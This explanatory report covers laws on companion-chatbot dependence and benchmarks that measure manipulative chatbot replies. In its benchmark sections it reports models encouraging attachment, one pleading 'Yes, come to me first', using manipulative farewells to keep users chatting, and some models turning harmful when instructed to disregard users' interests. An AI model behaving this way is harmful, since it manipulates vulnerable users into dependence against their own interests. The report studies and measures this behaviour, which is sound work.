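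The part about unpredictable rewards might have achieved little, because most chatbot conversations seem to reward the user nearly every time. It would have mattered most for features such as paid random draws. The part about encouraging engagement would have covered manipulative farewells, for which there is better evidence, but it was too broad, since even a good joke might encourage someone to come back the next day. A narrower rule against obstructing a user who wants to leave, like China's Article 19, would have avoided this problem.

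### New rules for minors

Just Security reports that Oregon and Washington have since also restricted manipulative engagement, specifically reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, through Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. These restrictions protect only minors, although the farewell experiments found that manipulative replies keep adults chatting too.

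The European Union is considering a rule about dependence itself. Goutbeek (2026) argued in a paper for the European Policy Centre that existing EU regulation was insufficient for AI companions and that the companions' design was central to their benefits and harms. In September, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says* that a new measure was likely within days and could cover addictive design.

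The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would prohibit chatbot designs likely to create emotional dependencies in minors. It would also limit the reuse of past conversations and require companies to assess risks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before the act can bind any company, and they may change Article 14.

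A rule about what a design is "likely" to do would let regulators act before a particular child was harmed. But they would need to know which designs create dependence, and there is little evidence on that. In the month-long UK trial, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most results. This gives some reason to doubt that limiting memory alone would reduce dependence much, although the participants were adults who talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes a day. Limits on reusing conversations may still be worthwhile for privacy.

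### Time rules and design rules compared

| Kind | Rule | People covered | Trigger or prohibited design | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | China, Article 18 | all users | every two hours of continuous use | in force |
| Time | California, SB 243 | users the operator knows are minors | at least every three hours of a continuing interaction | in force |
| Time | New York, section 1702 | all users | start of an interaction (at most once a day), then at least every three hours | in force |
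| Design | China, Articles 8 and 19 | all users | inducing dependence; obstructing exit | in force |
| Design | Oregon and Washington | minors | reward loops; simulated abandonment | from January 2027 |
| Design | EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | minors | designs likely to create emotional dependencies | proposal |
| Design | California, early SB 243 | all users | unpredictable rewards; encouraging more use | dropped before passage |

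A time rule relies on the user to respond to a message, while a design rule changes the chatbot for everyone it covers, including people who never reach two hours of use. Yao Rong, an education professor whom Zhong quotes, argues that pop-ups and a minors' mode do not prove that a platform has met its responsibilities. Regulators should also ask whether the design encourages people to keep interacting and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk.

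### Is there evidence for two or three hours?

The legislative documents don't explain the timing of their reminders. China's draft and final measures both use two hours, and New York's notification section uses three. Zhong quotes the engineer Zheng Qinghua, who presents China's reminder as protection against confusing AI with a person. That is a reason to have a reminder, but not to send it at two hours rather than one or four.

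California's committees discussed individual tragedies, the emotional pull of chatbots and free speech law, but neither the April nor the July analysis gives a basis for setting the reminder at three hours. The closest thing to usage data is a figure in the July analysis, taken from a statistics website, that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the service. A user who spent those two hours in one sitting would not reach a three-hour reminder. The figure could not justify a two-hour reminder either, because an average doesn't show where harm begins.

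Britain's gambling regulator at least chose its £150 threshold to cover about a fifth of active accounts. Lawmakers would need to know how many chatbot sessions last two or three hours to set a limit the same way. To choose a limit that separates harmful from harmless use, they would need to compare session lengths with users' sleep, work and attempts to cut down.

### Twenty short conversations

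Reminders based on continuous use can also go to the wrong person. Under a two-hour rule, Maya, whose many sessions averaged 18 minutes, would probably never get a reminder, but Daniel, the novelist, whose sessions averaged 143 minutes, would often get one.

Suppose another user, Lena, opens her companion app at 8 a.m., chats for 15 minutes, stops for 30 minutes and repeats this until 10:30 p.m. She has 20 sessions and spends five hours chatting. The number of reminders she receives depends on how the company measures a session.

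| How the company counts Lena's time | Two-hour rule | Three-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| the clock restarts after 15 minutes without a message | 0 | 0 |
| the clock restarts after an hour without a message, and shorter gaps count as use | 7 | 4 |
| the company adds up her chatting time over the day | 2 | 1 |

The first method is the most natural reading of "continuous," but under it Lena would never reach the two- or three-hour threshold. In New York she would still receive the daily opening notice, which would tell her only that she was not talking to a human. The second method exaggerates her use by treating her whole day as one session of 14 and a half hours. The choice of method therefore matters more than the choice between two and three hours, but all three laws leave the method to the companies.

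A daily total would better identify people like Lena, though it would also flag harmless heavy use. A reminder could also account for how often someone returns.

### The case for a simple clock

A company can follow a time-based rule using only timestamps, so it does not have to search private conversations for signs of dependence. Once regulators have defined a session, they can test compliance by timing one. An arbitrary time threshold is also easier to defend when reaching it only triggers a reminder.

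Design rules require more judgment than notice rules. Just Security, which favors treating emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, concedes that what is harmless comfort for one person can be dependency for another. A missed three-hour notice is easy to prove, which worried the business groups in California because a brief technical fault could expose a company to lawsuits.

But a rule that is easy to enforce may have little effect. Gambling pop-ups ended only about one in a hundred long sessions. The Chinese measures allow a chatbot to give its reminder within the conversation, so a companion could mention the time and then ask an intriguing question in the same message. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the reminder to appear on a separate screen that the character cannot comment on. They could also ask companies to report how many users stop after a reminder and how many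 return within an hour.

### Could limits cut off lonely users?

For some people, a companion chatbot may be the only company available late at night. Just Security cites research in which even brief chatbot conversations eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. By contrast, loneliness fell slightly in the trial in which Americans gave up AI assistants, but most of them used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

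This objection is weak against the reminders in China, California and New York, because users can dismiss them and continue. A compulsory lockout, however, could cut off a user who was seeking help in a crisis, so any hard limit would need an exception for emergencies and a route to human support.

Broad design rules can also take away support. In early July 2026, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, announced that they would shut down user-created characters around the day the measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. The measures left companies to judge what counted as continuing emotional interaction, and removing the characters was the safest course, even though the measures did not explicitly require it for adult users.

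Just Security describes users mourning characters modeled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. Some parents of young children were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, but many wanted the character they had lost. Smaller companion apps kept running, and the closures could leave some users worse off if they move to apps with weaker safeguards.

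The December draft would also have banned services that simulated an older user's relatives. The final measures replace this ban with a duty to guide older people toward healthy use, so a widow can still take comfort in a chatbot that imitates her husband. Article 20 requires companies to announce a closure in advance where they can, but it sets no minimum notice period, and users of Doubao and Qwen had about ten days' notice.

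## How should a companion chatbot be tested for compulsive use?

A provider might want to know whether Maya, a user who keeps exceeding her own time limit, is using its app compulsively. It might also want to know whether a new version of the app would lead more people to do so. To assess Maya, the provider needs evidence about her attempts to stop and how her use has harmed her. It has to compare groups of users to assess the new version, because a single case can't show whether the design was responsible. If 200 in 10,000 people struggle to stop using the old version and 300 in 10,000 struggle with the new one, the new version is worse, although nobody could tell which of the 300 it harmed.

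### Scoring replies before release

The cheapest tests of a design need no users. Researchers send a language model messages that invite it to encourage dependence, and another language model, called the judge, labels the replies. *DarkBench* (2025) used this method to look for many kinds of manipulative patterns. It gave each of 14 models 660 prompts and found the pattern it calls "user retention" most often in Llama 3 70B, at 97%. Those models are now long out of date, but later tests use much the same method.

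Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a test specifically for companionship. From 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional bonds with AI, they identified user behaviors such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models wrote 368 test messages showing these behaviors. A judge rates each reply for four traits that strengthen the bond: excessive agreement, claims to human-like qualities, encouragement to keep talking, and suggestions that the chatbot is better than people. It also rates four traits that set boundaries, such as directing the user to other people or declining to play a human role.

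In one test message, the user called the chatbot "the only one who truly understands me." Gemma 3 replied that this brightened its day, "in a manner of speaking," and that it was grateful for the user too. Claude Sonnet 4 welcomed the thanks but encouraged the user to nurture human relationships as well. OpenAI's o3-mini promised to be there at any time, then added that the user deserved support from people nearby. Because one reply can both strengthen the bond and set a boundary, the judge scores each trait separately.

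All four models in the 2025 test strengthened their bond with users more than they set boundaries, but their weak points differed in ways that a single total score would have hidden. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. When users described loneliness, grief or other troubles, it set as few boundaries as Gemma 3, and fewer than the other two models.

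A warm reply may not be a fault, since a person comforting someone might also offer to be there at any time. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, therefore applied INTIMA's measures to human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did more than the human supporters to encourage users to keep talking, and also agreed with users more. However, some models scored slightly below the human supporters on suggesting that the chatbot was better than people.

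### Testing longer conversations

Testing a chatbot on single messages may not show how it behaves after a user has confided in it for weeks. Kwok and colleagues built conversations that led up to equally personal messages in different ways, then compared the replies. In 119 of 832 comparisons (14%), the earlier conversation made a significant difference. In one case, a user had described panic attacks and then moved on to practical matters. Several messages later, the user mentioned having to find a project document, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave advice on what to do if the search set off another attack. The researchers don't know whether users would find such a reply attentive or unnecessary.

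*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond as a user becomes more attached. Claude Sonnet 4 played one of four users, such as Ray, a 58-year-old widower who opens with small talk. In the control condition, the user never becomes attached. In the others, the user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, expresses affection for it, relies on it in place of people, or does all three, and persists even if the chatbot objects. Each of eight models had 100 conversations of up to 12 messages and replies. Two judges scored every reply on seven signs, from 0 for setting a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the user. Both gave a 3 to a reply from Grok 4.1 Fast that began "Yes, come to me first" and promised to be available around the clock.

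With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older fast version of Grok. GPT-5 scored 0.40 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82. Larger and smaller models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests that training choices matter more than size. The models were free to use in April 2026, and all four companies' products change quickly.

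The ranking of the eight models is more trustworthy than any single score, because the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked them in almost the same order. This agreement also makes it less likely that Claude, which played the user as well as judging the replies, favored its own family. The judges disagreed much more about the size of the differences. Claude gave a 0 to 52% of replies, while GPT-5.2 did so for only 9%. The worst model's score was about seven times the best one's when Claude judged, but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 did. The judges also reached different verdicts on ten of the 24 comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control condition. No human has scored the replies, so there is no way to tell which judge is right.

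MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests newer models on 809 behaviors, most of them unrelated to dependence, with six simulated conversations per model for each behavior. In emotional conversations, the ten models avoided asking for further engagement in only 1.7% of cases and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%. If each figure covers one behavior, the models succeeded in one of 60 conversations on the first and eight of 60 on the second. These results are poor, but the conversations were few and deliberately difficult, and a friendly closing question may have counted as a failure.

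A model's behavior also depends on the instructions a company gives it. HumaneBench, created by the organization Building Humane Technology, tests models normally and then with an instruction to disregard people's interests. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that 67% of the 15 models began to behave harmfully after that instruction, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. MalwareTips' *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being* reports that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the lowest score on respecting users' attention. Companion apps add their own instructions, characters and memory to a model, so a provider needs to test the finished app as well as the underlying model.

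### Tests in system cards

AI companies also run their own tests for dependence and report the results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that more than 170 mental health experts helped make. By the company's own standards, the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced an "emotional reliance" test, in which language models check whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. It has included this test in its standard pre-release safety review since GPT-5.1.

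OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the test for users under 18. For these users, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The test uses some of the most challenging examples from real use, so its scores don't estimate how often a typical teenager receives a bad reply. A pass means only that the reply followed OpenAI's rules, which outsiders may think too strict or too lax.

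### Do these scores predict harm?

All of these tests measure a model's behavior without measuring its effects on users. A chatbot could score badly for affectionate language even if its users sleep well and see their friends. If someone stays up until three in the morning playing out an adventure story with a chatbot, it could still score well because the story contains no declarations of love or requests to stay.

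MIT Media Lab acknowledges that its scores do not directly measure effects on users and calls linking the two an essential next step. Researchers have so far made only partial attempts. Singh and colleagues describe one, AnthroBench, a test of human-like behavior whose creators checked its measurements in a study of 1,101 people. That study validates the test better than a second language model could, but the test measures human-like behavior, which is not itself harm.

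A month-long UK trial by Kirk and colleagues varied a model's warmth and measured the effect on people. Warmth increased separation distress but had no measurable effect on health. A benchmark that penalized warmth would therefore have correctly predicted attachment but wrongly predicted harm to health, at least for conversations of a few minutes a day.

Researchers could test whether the scores are linked to compulsive use by scoring several versions of a chatbot, randomly assigning people to them, and checking whether the versions with worse scores leave more people unable to control their use. Two versions would not be enough, because a meaningless score would rank them correctly half the time. With five versions, it would rank them all correctly only once in 120 attempts. Until someone runs this experiment, a good score does not show that an app is safe, though developers still have good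 reason to fix a reply that scores badly because it pleads with users to stay.

### Comparing versions after release

Once an app has users, its provider can test a design directly. Suppose a companion app uses the "before you go" line when users try to leave, and the provider wants to know whether this leads to compulsive use. The provider could remove the line for a randomly chosen half of the new users who agree to take part, and change nothing else. Removing a suspect feature for an experiment is easier to justify than adding one. New users are better subjects because existing users may grieve over any change to a companion they know.

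The comparison should last at least several weeks, because in a shorter one the provider could mistake a novelty effect for a lasting one. Unlike the participants in the UK trial, users should be free to talk for as long as they like, so that the provider can observe any loss of control.

| Outcome | How to measure it at the start and end |
|---|---|
| Impaired control | ask whether users have tried to cut down and failed, and count the days they exceed their own limits |
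| Sleep | a week of sleep diaries, or data from a wearable device if users consent |
| Social contact | hours spent with other people in the past week |
| Usage | sessions, minutes and night use from the log |

The provider should choose its main outcome in advance, because if it measures enough outcomes, one is likely to differ between groups by chance. It should also survey everyone it assigned to a version, including people who have deleted the app. If it surveyed only current users, a version that drove its unhappiest users away would look better than it was. Usage can help explain a result, but longer use alone would not count as harm. For example, if people slept worse and also used the app more after midnight, that would suggest late-night use was harming their sleep.

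Such a trial must be large because serious problems are probably uncommon. Small increases still matter, since a rise of one percentage point in an app with ten million users would affect 100,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in impaired control from 2% to 3% of users, the provider would need final answers from about 3,800 people per version. To detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%, it would need about 13,800 per version. The UK trial's groups were large enough to detect changes in average feelings but not a small increase in a rare problem.

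*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, in the 21-day trial comparing daily conversations with an AI companion to word games, the chatbot had no overall effect on social health, loneliness or human relationships. But with 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with people. Product testers could ask participants about loneliness and the wish for connection at the start, then check whether a version of the chatbot affects lonely or connection-seeking users differently.

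### Why retention and satisfaction mislead

Companies usually judge a new version by user satisfaction and retention (the share of users who keep using it). Both can improve while more people come to harm, as the invented figures below show.

| After eight weeks | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Still using the app | 6,000 | 6,600 |
| Satisfied, among those still using it | 80% | 84% |
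| Tried to cut down, failed, and suffered harm | 200 | 300 |

The 600 additional users of version B may include people who found it more helpful and people who wanted to leave but couldn't. Both groups count as successes when the measure is retention. Shen and colleagues found 11 Reddit entries about emotional manipulation by human-like chatbots. The examples include the warning Character.AI shows to people who delete their accounts. One user suspected that the company wanted upset children to change their minds at the last moment. Whatever the warning's purpose, each user who stayed because of it would raise the company's retention figure.

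Satisfaction is also misleading, because a chatbot can comfort someone every night and still keep them from getting enough sleep. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how companion chatbots reduce loneliness but can also create new forms of dependence. Dissatisfaction is more informative, since it was one of the best predictors of gambling problems in the Australian betting study. A fall in satisfaction therefore deserves investigation, but a rise does not show that a version is safe.

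### How many flagged users would be in trouble?

The provider may also want to use markers from its logs to find individual users who need help. If few users have a problem, even a fairly accurate marker will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Suppose an app has 100,000 users and 2% of them, or 2,000 people, use it compulsively. A marker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 1,600 of these people and miss 400. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 98,000 users, or 9,800 people. Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flags, or 14%, would be correct.

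If *p* is the share of users with the problem, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). The values used above for all three are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for a companion chatbot. The next table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Assumptions for 100,000 users | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
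|---|---|---|---|
| 2% affected, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| 10% affected, same marker | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 0.15% affected, same marker | 120 | 9,985 | 1% |
| 2% affected, sensitivity 82%, specificity 74% | 1,640 | 25,480 | 6% |
| 2% affected, sensitivity 50%, specificity 99% | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |

The 0.15% is OpenAI's figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as evidence that some users are at risk of dependence. It is not an estimate of compulsive use, and a companion app may well have a higher rate. The fourth row uses the Quebec gambling model's accuracy in its 2022 test. That model drew on years of research, so a specificity of 90% at the same sensitivity is optimistic for a first attempt with chatbots. The last row shows a stricter threshold, which makes about half the flags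 correct but misses half of the people in trouble.

A marker can still be useful even if only 14% of the users it flags have a problem. A flagged user is seven times as likely to have one as the average user, and the rate falls to about 0.5% among unflagged users. The provider could then ask flagged users whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and whether their use has harmed them. If 75% of the flagged users with a problem and 5% of the other flagged users said yes, 1,200 of the 1,690 people who said yes, or 71%, would have a problem. This assumes that people answer honestly, which they may not do if they expect to lose access.

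### A gentle reminder or a locked account

A flag needs to be more accurate when the provider's response to it could do more harm. A reminder that takes five seconds to read would take up less than 14 hours in total for the 9,800 people wrongly flagged, but locking their accounts would needlessly cut them all off from their companions.

Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a user who is in trouble, and *H* the harm of responding to one who is not. A response does more good than harm on average if the probability that the user is in trouble exceeds *H* / (*B* + *H*). Suppose a reminder helps an affected user by 10 units and annoys an unaffected one by 1. The probability then has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. If locking the account helps an affected user by 20 units and harms an unaffected one by 80, the probability has to exceed 80%.

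People will disagree about these values, but the conclusion about locking accounts doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If 14% of flagged users are affected, a lock would be justified only if it helped each affected user at least six times as much as it hurt each unaffected one. This is hard to believe, since a lock may hurt affected users too, by cutting them off during a crisis or sending them to another app. The reminder is easier to justify, but 14% is an average over everyone flagged. Users who barely crossed the threshold are less likely to be affected, so the provider should check that the reminder is worth sending to them too.

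Between these extremes, Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the chatbot's response to the user's behavior. If users keep letting the chatbot judge their relationships, it could ask for their own view before giving one. If they start to treat it as their only support, it could mention other sources of support. Nguyen and colleagues also want users and experts to help choose thresholds, because measuring a detector's accuracy doesn't show how bad each kind of mistake is. The periodic reminders that China, California and New York require avoid this problem because they depend on time or age, not on whether a user seems to be in trouble.

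### Checking a marker against interviews

To measure the marker's accuracy instead of assuming it, a provider has to find out which users are using the chatbot compulsively. The best available method is to interview users about failed attempts to stop and about harm to their sleep, work, money or relationships. The interviewers should not know whom the marker flagged, because they may look harder for problems in those people. The questions should leave out affection for the chatbot and long hours of use, which are poor guides to harm.

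A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 compulsive users. If the marker caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. The provider could save effort by interviewing 500 flagged and 500 unflagged users, and would then expect to find about 70 affected people in the first group and two in the second. The sensitivity estimate would depend heavily on the second number, because each unflagged person interviewed represents 177 others. Finding two affected people in that group would give an estimate of 82%, while finding five by chance would lower it to 64%.

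The provider would therefore have to screen many more unflagged users. It could, for example, send 10,000 of them a short questionnaire, then interview those who report a problem and some who do not. It would need to test the questionnaire first, since many existing scales do not separate dependence on AI from finding it useful. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* compares such scales with young adults' own judgments of whether they depend on AI, but very few of its participants used chatbots for companionship.

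A marker should also pass a test on new users whose data was not used to choose its threshold. The provider would have to repeat this test after a major redesign. For instance, if a new version no longer pleaded with users to stay, quick returns after a goodbye would become rarer, and those that remained might mean something different.

### Who can check the results?

Anyone with access to a model can repeat a test of its replies. Singh and colleagues published their code and all 800 conversations, which critics can rescore with another judge. But only the provider has the logs. Nguyen and colleagues relied on donated chats, but only 167 of the 303 companion users in the original survey agreed to donate, and 37 of these supplied only screenshots. Donated chats also don't let outsiders randomly assign users to different versions of the app.

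A company that tests its own product also has an interest in the result. If it finds that a profitable feature causes compulsive use, it must either remove the feature or explain why it did not. It could also define impaired control narrowly, stop the trial early or never publish the results. Outside researchers can have ties to the industry too. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports ImpactBench. A Google research award partly funded the study by Nguyen and colleagues, and one of the study's senior authors sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being. Such ties make it more important that someone without them can check the data, though they do not make the findings wrong.

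A provider could give outsiders access to data without handing over private conversations. Researchers could publish their analysis plan, then run the analysis on the company's computers and take away only group totals. An independent body could assign users to versions, collect the survey answers and publish the result whether or not the company approved. Game publishers have already done something similar by sharing play records with researchers. Chat text is much more sensitive than play records, but the product trial described above needs only session times and survey answers.

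### Is monitoring paternalistic?

Some users will object that their relationship with a chatbot is none of the company's business. Nguyen and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that a label such as "overreliance" carries assumptions about how people ought to find support and share intimacy. A housebound person with few visitors may rely on a chatbot far more than most users and be better off for it.

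One way to avoid imposing someone else's idea of a good life on users is to judge their use by their own goals. If a user sets a limit of 60 minutes and keeps exceeding it, the chatbot can tell her so. This approach doesn't cover people who are losing sleep or work but have never wanted to cut down. A provider could ask them about their use, but if they are adults and say they are content, it has little basis for going further. Children are a harder case, because they are less able to judge the risks and their parents have a legitimate say.

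The objection about privacy is stronger. Although the company already holds the data, a list of users who can't stay away is new information. Besides asking for consent or keeping the markers on the user's device, the provider could bar sales and engagement staff from seeing the results. Comparing versions is less intrusive still, because the provider needs to know how many people in each group are in trouble, not who they are. It can get that number from volunteers and leave everyone else unmonitored.
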